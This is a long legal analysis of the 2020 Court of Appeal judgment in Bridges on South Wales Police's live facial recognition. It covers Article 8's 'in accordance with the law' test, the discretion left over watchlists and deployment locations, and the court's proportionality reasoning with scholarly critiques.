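# The Bridges ruling on police facial recognition: the 2020 Court of Appeal judgment and Article 8's "in accordance with the law" test

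## What did South Wales Police do, and what does Article 8 require?

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with images of people the police are looking for. South Wales Police began a trial of it in 2017, with Home Office funding, and led national police testing of the technology. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, challenged the trial in court. He lost in the High Court in September 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020.

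The central issue in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act 1998. Article 8 protects private life and requires any interference with it by a public authority to be "in accordance with the law". The judges held that the rules at the time left officers too much discretion over whom they looked for and where. They rejected a separate argument that the force's use of facial recognition on two days was disproportionate.

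### How AFR Locate worked

The courts called the technology "automated facial recognition", or AFR, and the force used it in two ways. AFR Identify compared pictures of unknown suspects from past incidents with about 500,000 custody photographs. Bridges challenged only AFR Locate, the live system, which ran on a commercial product called NeoFace Watch.

For each deployment (one use of the system at a particular place and time), officers compiled a watchlist of images from the force's own databases, mostly custody photographs. The software reduced each face on the watchlist to a set of numerical measurements called a biometric template. Cameras on police vehicles or poles then filmed everyone who came within range. The software isolated each face in the live feed, made a template of it and compared it with the watchlist templates. Each comparison produced a similarity score, and a score above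 a fixed threshold triggered an alert.

Whoever chooses the threshold faces a trade-off, because lowering it produces more false alarms and raising it misses more wanted people. In the High Court judgment, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, Haddon-Cave and Swift (2019) noted that common settings aim for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%, and that most systems let the user change the setting. South Wales Police's own procedures set a ceiling of one false alert in 1,000. If that means one per 1,000 faces scanned, a rugby international in November 2017 at which cameras scanned about 21,500 faces could have produced about 21 false alerts without breaching the ceiling.

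An alert went first to a police officer operating the system, who compared the two images. If the officer thought they showed different people, nothing more happened. If they seemed to match, officers nearby might approach the person, make their own assessment, and use their ordinary powers of search or arrest. If a person triggered no alert, the system deleted their facial image and template at once, before any officer could see them. The force kept the ordinary CCTV footage and any match report, which included the person's name, for 31 days. It deleted the watchlist and any images that had triggered alerts within 24 hours.

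South Wales Police deployed AFR Locate about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, at events including rugby matches, pop concerts and an Elvis Presley festival. The system could scan 50 faces a second, and the force wanted it to process as many people as possible. It may have scanned around 500,000 faces in all, some more than once, and the overwhelming majority belonged to people who were not suspected of anything.

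Watchlists typically held 400 to 800 people, and the software's limit was 2,000. They included suspects, people wanted on warrants, escapees, missing and vulnerable people, people whose presence at an event caused concern, and people "simply of possible interest" for intelligence purposes. Listing a suspect required neither a minimum seriousness of offence nor a specific reason to expect them at the place in question, although in practice the force listed people suspected of offences in South Wales or wanted by its courts. Haddon-Cave and Swift found that the force generally used the software at places where it could scan the most faces, and sometimes at events with a history of disorder.

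The force used facial recognition openly. It advertised deployments on social media, put large notices on its vans and in the surrounding streets, and handed out cards. Even so, both courts thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned did not know it.

### Queen Street and the Motorpoint Arena

Bridges complained about two days in particular. On 21 December 2017 the force parked a marked van on Queen Street, a busy shopping street in central Cardiff, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm. It used three watchlists. One contained a single person suspected of a serious crime, another 382 people wanted on warrants, and the last 536 suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. Together they listed 919 people, well above the usual range. The software produced ten possible matches. Eight were correct and led to two arrests. Bridges said he came within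 six to ten feet of the van and saw no sign or warning before he was close to it.

The deployment of 27 March 2018 had a narrower purpose. The Motorpoint Arena was hosting a defence industry exhibition, and in earlier years people involved in protests there had caused criminal damage and made two hoax bomb calls. The cameras pointed at the arena's entrance. The watchlists covered six people whom police had arrested at the previous year's event, 347 people wanted on warrants, and 161 suspects whose alleged offences ranged from minor to very serious. There were no false alerts and no arrests. The one correct match was a woman with a suspended prison sentence for a false bomb report the year before. Officers told the event commander that she was there but took no further action. Bridges was protesting outside. He said he was 25 to 30 metres from the van, and nearer at one point.

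Bridges was not on the watchlist on either day. By the time he sued, in October 2018, the force had long since deleted the footage, so nobody could check whether the cameras had captured his image. The force accepted, for pragmatic reasons, that they had, so the courts could address the legal questions.

Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, supported Bridges. The Chief Constable of South Wales Police defended the claim, and the Home Secretary, who had helped to fund the police trial of facial recognition, opposed it as an interested party. Two regulators intervened. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, agreed with Bridges that the rules were inadequate. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who promotes the government's code on surveillance cameras but cannot enforce it, told the High Court that the code offered a full system of regulation. The Police and Crime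 Commissioner for South Wales also made written submissions on appeal. All sides treated the litigation as a test case and wanted guidance before police forces adopted the technology nationally.

### What Article 8 asks

Article 8(1) gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. Article 8(2) lets a public authority interfere with that right only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including public safety and the prevention of crime. A court therefore first asks whether there was an interference. If there was, the authority has to justify it.

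South Wales Police argued that there was no interference with Article 8 rights. It said that people in a public street expect others to see and film them, and that a computer that discards a face almost instantly does too little to count as interference. Haddon-Cave and Swift disagreed. They found that AFR Locate went much further than taking a photograph, because it extracted biometric data that could identify a person precisely. It made no difference that faces are on public view, since fingerprints have legal protection even though the ridges of a fingertip are also visible. Capturing, storing and processing such data "even momentarily" was enough to interfere with Article 8 rights.

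Justifying the interference then raises three questions, which are easy to run together:

- Do the police have the legal power to do this at all?
- Do adequate rules govern how they use the power?
- Was the use proportionate, meaning justified by what it achieved?

A police force can breach Article 8 even when an officer has the power to set up the cameras and uses them sensibly, if nothing except that officer's judgment determines whose faces go on the list. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a later challenge to the London force's facial recognition policy, Holgate and Farbey (2026) described the adequacy of the rules as "an anterior legal question". If the rules are inadequate, Article 8 is violated and the court does not need to consider proportionality. The claimants accepted that the police had the power and did not argue proportionality, so the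 dispute was entirely about the rules.

On what makes rules adequate, the parties to Bridges's appeal had no material disagreement. They accepted six principles that the Divisional Court (a High Court bench of two or more judges, here Haddon-Cave and Swift) had drawn from earlier cases:

1. The measure must have some basis in domestic law and be compatible with the rule of law, which requires it to be accessible and foreseeable.
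2. Accessible means published and comprehensible. Foreseeable means that people can see what the consequences may be for them, and that the scope of officials' discretion does not depend in practice on "the will of those who apply it".
3. The law must protect people against arbitrary decisions, by indicating clearly enough how far the discretion extends and how officials should exercise it.
4. A discretionary power may be flexible, since an over-rigid scheme can itself cause unjustified interference, but it needs safeguards against discretion that is too broad.
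5. The rules need not be in a statute, provided that they operate within a framework of law and there are effective means of enforcing them.
6. Reasonable predictability does not require the law to answer every possible question in advance.

"Arbitrary" here covers decisions that an official makes on a whim, out of malice or favour, or for a purpose other than the power's own. The principles guard against the possibility of such decisions, so a claimant need not show that any officer acted in bad faith.

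Both sides could accept all six principles and still disagree about the result, because the third calls for detail while the last three leave room for judgment. The fifth matters most to a police force, because it allows the force's own policy to count as "law". The Court of Appeal confirmed this, provided that the force publishes the policy. It relied on *Munjaz v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights had accepted that a high-security hospital's own policy on secluding patients was clear enough to satisfy Article 8. Bridges therefore could not win merely by pointing out that Parliament had never passed an Act on facial recognition.

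### Why the claim failed in 2019

In the Divisional Court, Bridges argued that the police needed an Act of Parliament authorising them to use facial biometrics, as they have for fingerprints and DNA. The judges, Haddon-Cave and Swift, answered that the common law, which is developed through court decisions, gives the police a broad power to take steps to prevent and detect crime, including gathering and storing information. Parliament had to legislate for fingerprints and DNA swabs because taking them would otherwise be an assault, but facial recognition cameras involve no physical contact. The police also had statutory authority to keep and use the custody photographs on the watchlists.

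The Supreme Court said in *Catt* (2015), a case about police records on a peace campaigner, that the common law power does not extend to "intrusive methods" of obtaining information. Haddon-Cave and Swift took this to mean physical intrusion, such as entering a home, and called AFR Locate no more intrusive than CCTV in the street. Earlier in the judgment, however, they had found that the system went much further than photography. The two statements are consistent only if "intrusive" has a narrower meaning for police powers than for privacy. The Court of Appeal did not have to decide the point, because by then Bridges accepted that the force had the power to deploy the system.

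Bridges wanted the rules to specify when and where the police could use AFR Locate, who could go on a watchlist, where the images could come from, and what could happen to the data. He suggested limiting watchlists to "serious criminals at large". The Information Commissioner did not ask for a watchlist that narrow, but she wanted the law to define the categories of people who could be listed and an independent body to authorise each use.

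Haddon-Cave and Swift thought three layers of existing rules were sufficient when taken together. The first, the Data Protection Act 2018, requires the police to process personal data lawfully and fairly, for specified purposes, and for no longer than necessary. Any processing of biometric data that identifies individuals must be "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. These principles apply to all kinds of police data, but the judges saw no need for a special regime just because a technology was new.

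The second layer was the Surveillance Camera Code, which the Home Secretary issued in 2013. Chief officers must have regard to the Code, whose 12 guiding principles require, among other things, a specified purpose and a pressing need for any camera system. The Code also mentions facial recognition directly and says a human should always intervene before a decision that harms someone.

South Wales Police's own documents made up the third. The most important was its Standard Operating Procedure, which covered signs, data retention, officers' roles and how watchlists were compiled. Reports written before each deployment recorded its purpose and the reasons for it, and another policy covered sensitive data. The judges accepted that the force might improve these documents as the trial went on, but did not treat this as evidence that they were already deficient. They thought it "neither necessary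 nor practical" for legislation to define exactly which offences could put someone on a watchlist.

The dates are a problem for this reasoning. The 2018 Act came into force two months after the Motorpoint deployment, and the police did not publish their operating procedures until November 2018, so a shopper on Queen Street in December 2017 could not have consulted either. This objection is weaker for the other half of the claim, which challenged the police's continuing use of the system.

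Haddon-Cave and Swift also expected the courts to reconsider whether the rules were adequate as the technology developed. The Court of Appeal found this "a little curious", because an interference either is in accordance with the law or is not, and the standard is no lower when the police are only testing the technology.

The Divisional Court found the rules adequate, held that both deployments struck a fair balance, and dismissed the data protection and equality claims. Bridges appealed on five grounds: (1) the rules were inadequate; (2) the two deployments were disproportionate; (3) the force's data protection impact assessment, which the 2018 Act requires before high-risk processing, was defective; (4) the Divisional Court should have ruled on whether the force had a proper policy document for sensitive data; and (5) the force had breached its public sector equality duty by not properly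 investigating whether the software was biased by race or sex. The three Court of Appeal judges unanimously accepted grounds 1, 3 and 5 and rejected the other two (*Press Summary*, 2020).

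## Why did the Court of Appeal find the legal framework insufficient?

Because both sides accepted the six principles, the appeal depended on how detailed the rules for live facial recognition had to be to satisfy them. Jason Beer, who represented South Wales Police, argued for what he called a "relativist approach", under which a more intrusive measure needs a more precise law. He took the idea from a 2009 judgment by Lord Justice Laws. The force argued that AFR Locate resembled photography or CCTV, so fairly general rules would be enough under this approach. Dan Squires, who represented Bridges, also accepted the approach, and the Court of Appeal adopted it. The judges then had to decide how intrusive the technology was.

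### Between DNA records and protest records

The Court of Appeal compared AFR Locate with two earlier cases about information that British police had kept on people without convictions. The more serious intrusion was in *S and Marper v the United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2008. Police had taken fingerprints and DNA from a child suspected of attempted robbery and from a man accused of harassing his partner. A court acquitted the child and prosecutors dropped the case against the man, but the law still allowed the police to keep the material. The European judges held that this "blanket and indiscriminate" power breached Article 8. It applied whatever the offence or the suspect's age, had no time limit, and gave acquitted people little chance of getting their records removed. The judges added that such databases need "clear, detailed rules" on matters such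 as storage, access and destruction.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (on the application of Catt) v Commissioner of Police* (2015) was at the other end. John Catt, a 91-year-old peace campaigner with no convictions, objected to police records of demonstrations he had attended, many of them organised by a group opposed to a Brighton weapons manufacturer. Some of the group's supporters had been violent. Most entries recorded only Catt's presence, date of birth and address. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, held that the Data Protection Act 1998, a code of practice and police guidance together gave the records an adequate legal basis. He reasoned that the "infinite variety of situations" made a complete code impossible, so principles that officials could apply predictably were enough, even if Catt could not know precisely what the police would store or for how long.

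South Wales Police relied on *Catt* more than on any other case. Squires argued that it applied only to the retention of information, not its collection. The Court of Appeal answered that Lord Sumption had opened his judgment by describing the case as one about both. This answer is rather thin, because Lord Sumption's next sentence identified the issue as police practice on retention, and he recorded that Catt accepted the police's right to make the records.

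Even so, the judges did not think *Catt* settled the matter. They accepted that officers may watch people in public, write down what they see and take photographs, but they placed live facial recognition "somewhere in between" the two precedents, for four reasons:

- The technology was new.
- It captured and processed the faces of large numbers of people, the vast majority of whom were of no interest to the police.
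- The data were "sensitive" under the Data Protection Act 2018, a status that ordinary photographs do not have.
- The processing was automated.

The judges gave the first and last reasons one short sentence each. Novelty alone seems a weak ground for stricter rules, but the judges could have supported both points with *S and Marper*. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights said that a state claiming "a pioneer role" in new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance, and that safeguards matter more when police process personal data automatically. South Wales Police was leading the national tests, so the description fits it well.

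A more serious difficulty is that only one end of this scale, the Supreme Court's decision in *Catt*, is a ruling on the quality of the law. In *S and Marper*, the European Court of Human Rights left that question open and found the retention disproportionate. It took the same approach in *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), where it criticised the police's shifting definitions of "domestic extremism" but decided the case on the ground that the police had no pressing need to keep holding Catt's data. Two of the seven judges, Koskelo and Felici, would have held the law itself inadequate. The Court of Appeal noted the result in one paragraph and continued to use the Supreme Court's decision as its benchmark.

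The middle position still mattered in practice. Lord Sumption had accepted rules that let the police hold data only when necessary for police purposes, which included preserving order and performing any legal duty. In *Bridges* the judges observed that the rules for AFR Locate likewise required, in substance, only a proper law enforcement purpose and that using the system be necessary to achieve it. They thought this was too little for a technology that scans everyone who walks past.

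### Three layers of rules

The Court of Appeal found that the legal framework did not adequately limit whom the police could put on a watchlist or where they could deploy the cameras. At the hearing, these issues were called the "who question" and the "where question". On both, the judges wrote, "too much discretion is currently left to individual police officers". They looked for answers in the three layers of rules that had satisfied Haddon-Cave and Swift in 2019.

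Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 deals specifically with law enforcement. The judges called its protections an important part of the framework but held that the Act was not sufficient by itself, which nobody had argued it was. The trouble is that a necessity test depends on the purpose an officer starts from. An officer who wants to arrest people who have failed to turn up at court can say which faces the system needs, but almost any face might be useful for gathering intelligence. Koskelo and Felici had made a similar point about Catt's records, writing that when nobody has properly defined the purpose, data protection principles "become diluted, possibly to the extent of practical irrelevance".

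The Surveillance Camera Code came closer to answering the "who" question. Under the Code, an operator should have "a clear policy" for deciding whose details go on the watchlist that the software searches. But the Code did not cover what that policy should contain or how to choose locations. The judges remarked that, since the Code already covered facial recognition, it could in principle set requirements on both.

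The Surveillance Camera Commissioner had also published guidance on police facial recognition, first in October 2018. It made suggestions about the images on watchlists, but it set no requirements for local policies on who could be listed and gave no guidance on what those policies should include about where the technology could be used. The police had no legal duty to have regard to the guidance, and it appeared months after both Cardiff deployments.

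### "Other persons where intelligence is required"

That left the force's own documents, and when the judges asked about watchlists, Beer took them first to its Privacy Impact Assessment. The assessment listed people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges regarded the first three categories as objective but said the last "could cover anyone who is of interest to the police".

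The intelligence category refers only to what the police would like to know. Suppose an officer wants to know whether a woman who once shared a house with a suspect will attend a rally. One officer might put her on the watchlist and another might not, and both would have followed the policy. She could not have predicted the decision or shown afterwards that it broke a rule. By contrast, if a man is listed because a court issued a warrant when he missed his trial, any officer can look up the warrant, and a judge can later check whether the police were right to list him. Deciding who is "vulnerable" also takes judgement, but the word at least refers to something about the person.

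For example, the police listed six people at the Motorpoint Arena because of their arrests the year before. Five of them had convictions, and the police had an understandable reason for wanting to know if they came back. Yet a previous arrest at an event did not put anyone in the first three categories, so the force seems to have needed the fourth, or something equally open-ended, to list them. A good reason in a particular case does not solve the problem, because an officer could have used the same wording to list people for bad reasons.

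Beer's other documents did not help his case. The later data protection impact assessment left out the intelligence category, although the force's watchlists had included people of intelligence interest, so the two documents gave different accounts of who could be listed. The Standard Operating Procedure required watchlists to be "proportionate and necessary" and told officers to record their reasons before a deployment. It named four main factors: the size of the list, the quality of the images, where they came from, and the "rationale for inclusion". The judges held that none of this governed who could go on the list. Image quality affects how well the software works, and requiring officers to record a rationale does not tell them which reasons are good enough.

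Bridges won on this point although he was not on the watchlist on either day. The judges did not explain the connection, but it can be inferred. The police scan every passer-by to compare them with the list, so if the rules set no real limit on the list, the purpose of the scan has no real limit either.

### The choice of location

Beer could not point to any rule on the "where" question. The operating procedure specified who made the decision. Wherever possible, this was the Silver Commander, the officer in tactical charge of an operation. Otherwise, an inspector in the force's digital division approved the reasons. The impact assessment recorded that the force had used the system at "all event types", from large music and sporting events to indoor arenas. The judges objected that this described past use without setting out where the force was allowed to use the system. The officer's rank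 made no difference, since a senior officer had no more criteria to apply than a junior one.

The judges suggested that a policy could, for example, require reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be at the location. They also thought that a good answer to the "who" question might settle the "where" question, because the police will often, perhaps always, choose a location based on whom they expect to find there.

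This test works best with short, specific watchlists. If a watchlist includes every suspect in the force's area, like the one at Queen Street, an officer could reasonably expect to find somebody on it in almost any busy street in Cardiff, so the test would rule out very little.

### What the judges asked for and what they left open

The judges also wanted the force to make a rule of its existing practice of almost instantly deleting data on anyone who did not match the watchlist. They called this deletion "crucial" and said that policies should make clear that the law requires it. Thomas Yarrow, who was junior counsel for the Home Secretary, wrote in Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) that the documents should state that deletion should happen, not only that it does. If a force changed the software's settings to stop this deletion, it would be acting unlawfully under a binding rule,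 whereas a description would only become out of date.

The Court of Appeal asked for little beyond this. It did not require a new Act of Parliament, since published local policies could count as law. It declined to say whether the rules should be national, though it thought some consistency between forces would be prudent and suggested that the Home Secretary could amend the Code to provide it. It also refused to design the policies, but noted that they would have to respect the principle of "neither confirm nor deny", under which the authorities may refuse to say whether they are interested in a particular person.

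The judges did not ban live facial recognition. UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* concluded that the police needed only a narrower policy, adequate data protection and equality assessments, and a more detailed document on sensitive data, which it called "simple". That is a fair summary of the paperwork, but the judges did not specify how narrow a watchlist category has to be, so a force drafting a new policy would have to work that out itself.

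### Arguments the court refused

Squires asked the judges to consider what would happen if the police connected the country's CCTV network to AFR Locate and could track a person's movements anywhere. He relied on Lord Kerr's view, dissenting in *Beghal* (2015), that the legality of a power depends on its potential reach and not on how sparingly officials use it. The judges declined to consider this scenario and examined only the interference in front of them, a local deployment by one force, leaving other uses to future cases. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, objected that this approach is poorly suited to new surveillance technology, because the effect on any one person may be minor while the real issue is the privacy of large groups or even the whole population.

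The refusal is also slightly at odds with the rest of the judgment. When the judges condemned the intelligence category, they considered whom it *could* cover, without asking whom the force had listed under it. One can reconcile the two by distinguishing the potential reach of existing rules, which did matter to the court, from speculation about a system that nobody has built.

The Information Commissioner relied on *Tele2 and Watson*, a decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case concerned, among other laws, a British Act under which the Home Secretary could order telecoms companies to keep records of the public's communications, showing who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The EU judges set strict conditions for such laws, including that a court or an independent body should give approval beforehand, except in urgent cases.

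The Court of Appeal gave three reasons for not relying on the EU case. The EU judges had mainly been considering proportionality, they were applying specific provisions of EU law, and the surveillance in that case was covert, whereas South Wales Police used its cameras openly.

Squires also argued that a court's power to review an interference afterwards is of little use to people who never learn that it happened. The judges replied that the force had done all it reasonably could to publicise its deployments. That may be true, but they had already accepted that many of the people scanned were probably unaware of it, and police signs did not help people who missed them to sue.

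### The declarations

Bridges had originally claimed damages as well as declarations, which are a court's formal statements of the legal position. By the end of the appeal, both sides agreed that a declaration was the only remedy required, but they disagreed on its wording. The judges chose South Wales Police's wording because it reflected their judgment more accurately. They declared that the force's use of live facial recognition on the two days in Cardiff "and on an ongoing basis" was not in accordance with the law. They did not order the force to stop using the technology. The force confirmed that it would not appeal.

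A second declaration concerned the data protection impact assessment. Under section 64 of the 2018 Act, the assessment must cover the risks to people's rights and the measures that will address them. The judges thought some of the criticisms of the force's assessment unfair, because the force had recognised that Article 8 was relevant and the text made clear that the cameras would capture large numbers of people. But the force had assumed that its use of the system would comply with Article 8. Once the judges had found that it did not, the assessment failed as an "inevitable consequence", because the force had not assessed the risks created by the two gaps or proposed measures to address them.

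The court's third declaration was that the force had breached its public sector equality duty. There was no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, but the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out, and the manufacturer would not release the details of its training data for commercial reasons. An officer's review of 290 alerts could not establish whether the software was biased, because he did not know the race or sex of everyone the cameras had scanned. Having a human check each match was not enough either, because people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

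## Why did the court reject the proportionality challenge?

Bridges also argued that the two Cardiff deployments would have breached Article 8 even under adequate rules, because the police scanned too many people for too little benefit. The Court of Appeal acknowledged that this argument could not change the result, since it had already found the rules inadequate. The judges still addressed it, in paragraphs 131 to 144 of the judgment, because they had heard full argument on the point.

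Such remarks, which English lawyers call *obiter dicta*, are not binding. Other courts must follow only the reasoning on which a decision depends. A High Court judge may therefore depart from this passage, but few would do so lightly, since the panel included the Master of the Rolls, who is the head of civil justice in England and Wales, and the President of the Queen's Bench Division.

### The one question in dispute

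British courts usually test proportionality with four questions from *Bank Mellat* (2013), a Supreme Court case about financial restrictions on an Iranian bank:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Given all this and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

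Bridges did not dispute the first two parts of the proportionality test, that the police had a legitimate aim and that facial recognition was rationally connected to it. The third part asks whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough. In 2019 he suggested that the police could have put more ordinary CCTV around the Motorpoint Arena, but the Divisional Court answered that CCTV could not have shown whether anyone there was on the watchlist. His barrister, Dan Squires, did not pursue the point on appeal, so the only part still in dispute was whether the police had struck a fair balance.

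Even on that question, the appeal judges were reviewing the 2019 assessment rather than weighing the evidence afresh. Squires accepted that the test was whether that assessment was "wrong", so he needed to find a mistake in its method. The court's finding that there was no such mistake is a weaker endorsement of the deployments than a fresh decision in their favour would have been.

### How the 2019 judges struck the balance

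Haddon-Cave and Swift said they would scrutinise the deployments closely, because the police need "cogent and robust reasons" to process sensitive data about the public. They were satisfied with the deployments on both days. The force had used the cameras openly, for a limited time and in a small area, to look for particular people. It had made two arrests on Queen Street and recognised the hoax bomber at the arena. Nobody was wrongly arrested, and only Bridges complained. They weighed this against the effect on Bridges. The software had processed and discarded his face almost instantly, and no officer had tried to identify him or spoken to him.

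The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because many of the people scanned probably did not know it had happened. The judges also said rather little about the effect on Bridges himself. According to his lawyers' written case, the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument* (2020), he had found the cameras at the protest "particularly distressing" and thought they might keep people away from demonstrations. The 2019 judges did not mention either point when they struck the balance.

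Bridges also objected that the police were not looking only for serious criminals. Haddon-Cave and Swift replied that the contents of the watchlist made no difference to him, since the software would have scanned him in the same way whoever was on it. Including everyone wanted on a warrant therefore added a public benefit without affecting the claimant. On this reasoning, adding almost any name to the watchlist makes the scanning more proportionate, provided that the person suing is not on the list. The judges accepted, however, that anyone listed without sufficient reason would probably have their own Article 8 claim.

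The court had some evidence that the technology worked. When the police trialled it, it led to arrests or other disposals in 37 cases where they had been unable to find the person by existing methods.

### Whose privacy counts?

Squires's first criticism of this assessment was that a court should consider the benefits the police could reasonably expect beforehand, as well as the actual results. The appeal judges thought this might well be right but said that it helped the police. That is true of the Motorpoint Arena deployment, which led to no arrests. It is less clear for Queen Street, where there were two arrests, because the force averaged only 0.88 per deployment.

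Bridges's main criticism was that Haddon-Cave and Swift had weighed only the impact on him and ignored everyone else who walked past the cameras. He relied on two Supreme Court cases. In *Tigere* (2015), a challenge to the rules on student loans, Lady Hale had referred to the impact on "the appellant and others in her position". In *Christian Institute* (2016), which concerned the sharing of information about children in Scotland, the court had described the test as weighing the effects on "the persons to whom it applies". Beer, for the police, pointed out that Lady Hale had also used the singular in the same paragraph. The Court of Appeal refused to decide a human rights question by whether earlier judgments had used the singular or the plural.

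The judges gave two answers of their own. The first was that Bridges had complained only about the effect on himself. His claim challenged the use of the technology "against him" on two occasions, and its continuing use because the police might use it against him again. In paragraph 140 the judges accepted that a court may well need to count everyone affected when someone challenges a general measure, such as a policy or an Act of Parliament, but they said Bridges had challenged two specific deployments.

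The court's second answer would apply even if the first were wrong. It held that the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and that a very slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". The judges added that proportionality calls for judgement and is "not a question of simple multiplication".

### Twelve thousand faces and one arrest

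The police gave no figure for the faces they scanned on either day, but Bridges's lawyers worked out averages from the force's data on 66 deployments between September 2017 and September 2019. The average deployment produced 2.35 positive alerts and 0.88 arrests. In deployments where the force had counted faces, it scanned an average of about 12,000.

If a court considers only the intrusion on one person, it weighs roughly one arrest against a single face that the software measures and then deletes. The arrest easily outweighs the scan, and would do so just as easily if the police had scanned a million people to make it, because the comparison leaves out the number of people scanned.

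If the court counts everyone scanned, it has to ask whether one arrest justifies about 13,600 brief intrusions. The ratio in London was less favourable. *Automated facial recognition and policing* (Purshouse and Campbell, 2022) cites Metropolitan Police figures showing that ten trials scanned about 180,000 people and led to nine arrests or other actions, or one for every 20,000 people. This might still be worthwhile, particularly if the person arrested is dangerous, but that is no longer obvious.

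The obvious objection to the first method is that it counts the benefits to the whole community but the intrusion on only one person. One could correct this by comparing the deployment's total benefits with the total intrusion on everyone scanned. Alternatively, one could compare the intrusion on a single passer-by with the roughly 1 in 13,600 chance that scanning that person will lead to an arrest.

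These two corrections are mathematically the same. Let *c* be the intrusion on one person, *b* the benefit of one arrest, *N* the number of people scanned and *A* the number of arrests. Under the first, the test is whether *N* × *c* is less than *A* × *b*, and under the second, whether *c* is less than (*A* ÷ *N*) × *b*. Haddon-Cave and Swift in effect asked whether *c* is less than *A* × *b*, leaving out *N*.

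Nobody can really put a number on *c* or *b*, and the appeal judges were right that balancing is not arithmetic. But judges can still take numbers into account, as the 2019 judges did when they counted arrests.

A better defence is that some burdens are too slight to add up. Most people would not let a stranger die to spare a million others a moment's itch, however large the total discomfort. If the judges meant something like this, their remark about multiplication is reasonable. But this defence is most persuasive when the benefit is preventing grave harm, and the two Queen Street arrests were for less serious matters. The police arrested one person on suspicion of a public order offence and criminal damage, and the other for breaching a community order. Bridges's lawyers said most arrests in the trial were for relatively minor offences.

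They also asked where the limit would lie, arguing that if the police may scan 10,000 people to make one minor arrest, they may presumably scan 1,000,000 to make 100. The judges' approach seems to give no reason to object even to scanning 1,000,000 people for a single arrest. Any limit would have to come from the third *Bank Mellat* question or from the rules themselves.

The first answer, about pleading, is easier to defend. Only the victim of a breach can sue under the Human Rights Act, so it is natural to focus on the measure's effect on the claimant. But a rule about who can sue does not require judges to ignore the effects on everyone else when they weigh the measure. Tigere was also an individual claimant, yet the judges in *Bridges* accepted that counting the effects on other people might be appropriate in a case like hers, because she was challenging a general rule.

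### The tension with Ground 1

The same judges took into account, when deciding how precise the rules had to be, that the cameras processed large numbers of people of no interest to the police. It is odd that they treated scale as making the technology more intrusive for that purpose but gave it no weight when deciding whether its use was proportionate.

The distinction in paragraph 140 makes the judgment consistent in form. Rules are a general measure, so a court judging them must consider everyone they expose to the cameras, while a claim about two particular days can be narrower. But this means the result may depend on how a claimant's lawyers draft the claim. Someone who challenged a force's whole policy as disproportionate could ask the court to consider everyone the policy affects. Nobody has yet tested this, because the claimants in *Thompson and Carlo* did not argue proportionality.

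### What scholars made of it

Purshouse and Campbell called the court's assessment "formalistic, not internally consistent, and unduly brief". They thought the judges could have treated the deployments as a general measure, because the cameras affected anyone in those parts of Cardiff at the time and both courts had described the case as a review of an ongoing trial. They conceded that Bridges should have framed the argument more broadly. His lawyers had limited this ground of appeal to the two deployments, which makes it harder to blame the judges for doing the same.

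They also doubted that the effect on anyone could be "negligible", given that the courts had compared facial biometrics with fingerprints and DNA and called the information "intrinsically private". This seems less contradictory than they suggest, because a court can hold that Article 8 covers a kind of information and still find that a particular use of it, lasting less than a second, did little harm.

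In their view, a wider count would not have changed the outcome, because courts give the state more latitude over general measures of economic or social strategy. This may concede too much, since scanning faces in the street does not obviously belong in that category, and Haddon-Cave and Swift had said that it called for close scrutiny.

Zalnieriute, in *Burning Bridges* (2021), objected that the judges saw "small separate harms affecting individuals" where they should have seen one harm to the whole population. Her main concern was protest, because people who expect the police to identify them may stay at home or keep their opinions to themselves. Adding up the milliseconds for which software holds each face does not measure that loss, so this objection is better than the one about multiplication, which depends on adding up trivial harms. She acknowledged, however, that Bridges had dropped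 his separate claims under Articles 10 and 11, which protect free expression and assembly, before the first hearing. She also wrote that the court had declared the technology proportionate "in principle", but the court found only that the 2019 judges made no error in assessing its use on two days in Cardiff.

Supporters of the judgment have tended to defend its practical result more than this passage. In *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, Gikay argues against a complete ban and for gradual changes to the existing framework, including national rules on watchlists and limits on the place, time and context of deployments, based on necessity and proportionality. These proposals are compatible with the view that a court should count everyone scanned when assessing proportionality.

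### *Glukhin v Russia*

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered a much harsher use of facial recognition than the one in *Bridges*. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing up to five years in prison. Police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel and identified Glukhin within two days. They arrested him at an underground station a week after his protest and, he said, told him that facial recognition cameras had picked him out. A court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration that involved a "quickly (de)assembled object".

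Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The judges accepted that the police had used it, because the government had not denied it and nobody had offered another explanation for how the police found him so quickly.

The European judges considered the quality of the law and the necessity of the interference together, whereas the English judges had treated them as separate steps. They said that facial recognition needs detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, especially when it is used live. They had "strong doubts" about Russian law, which did not limit the situations or purposes for which the police could use the technology, or the categories of people they could target. The government had not pointed to any procedures for authorisation or supervision either. These gaps resemble the "who" and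 "where" questions in *Bridges*, but were far wider.

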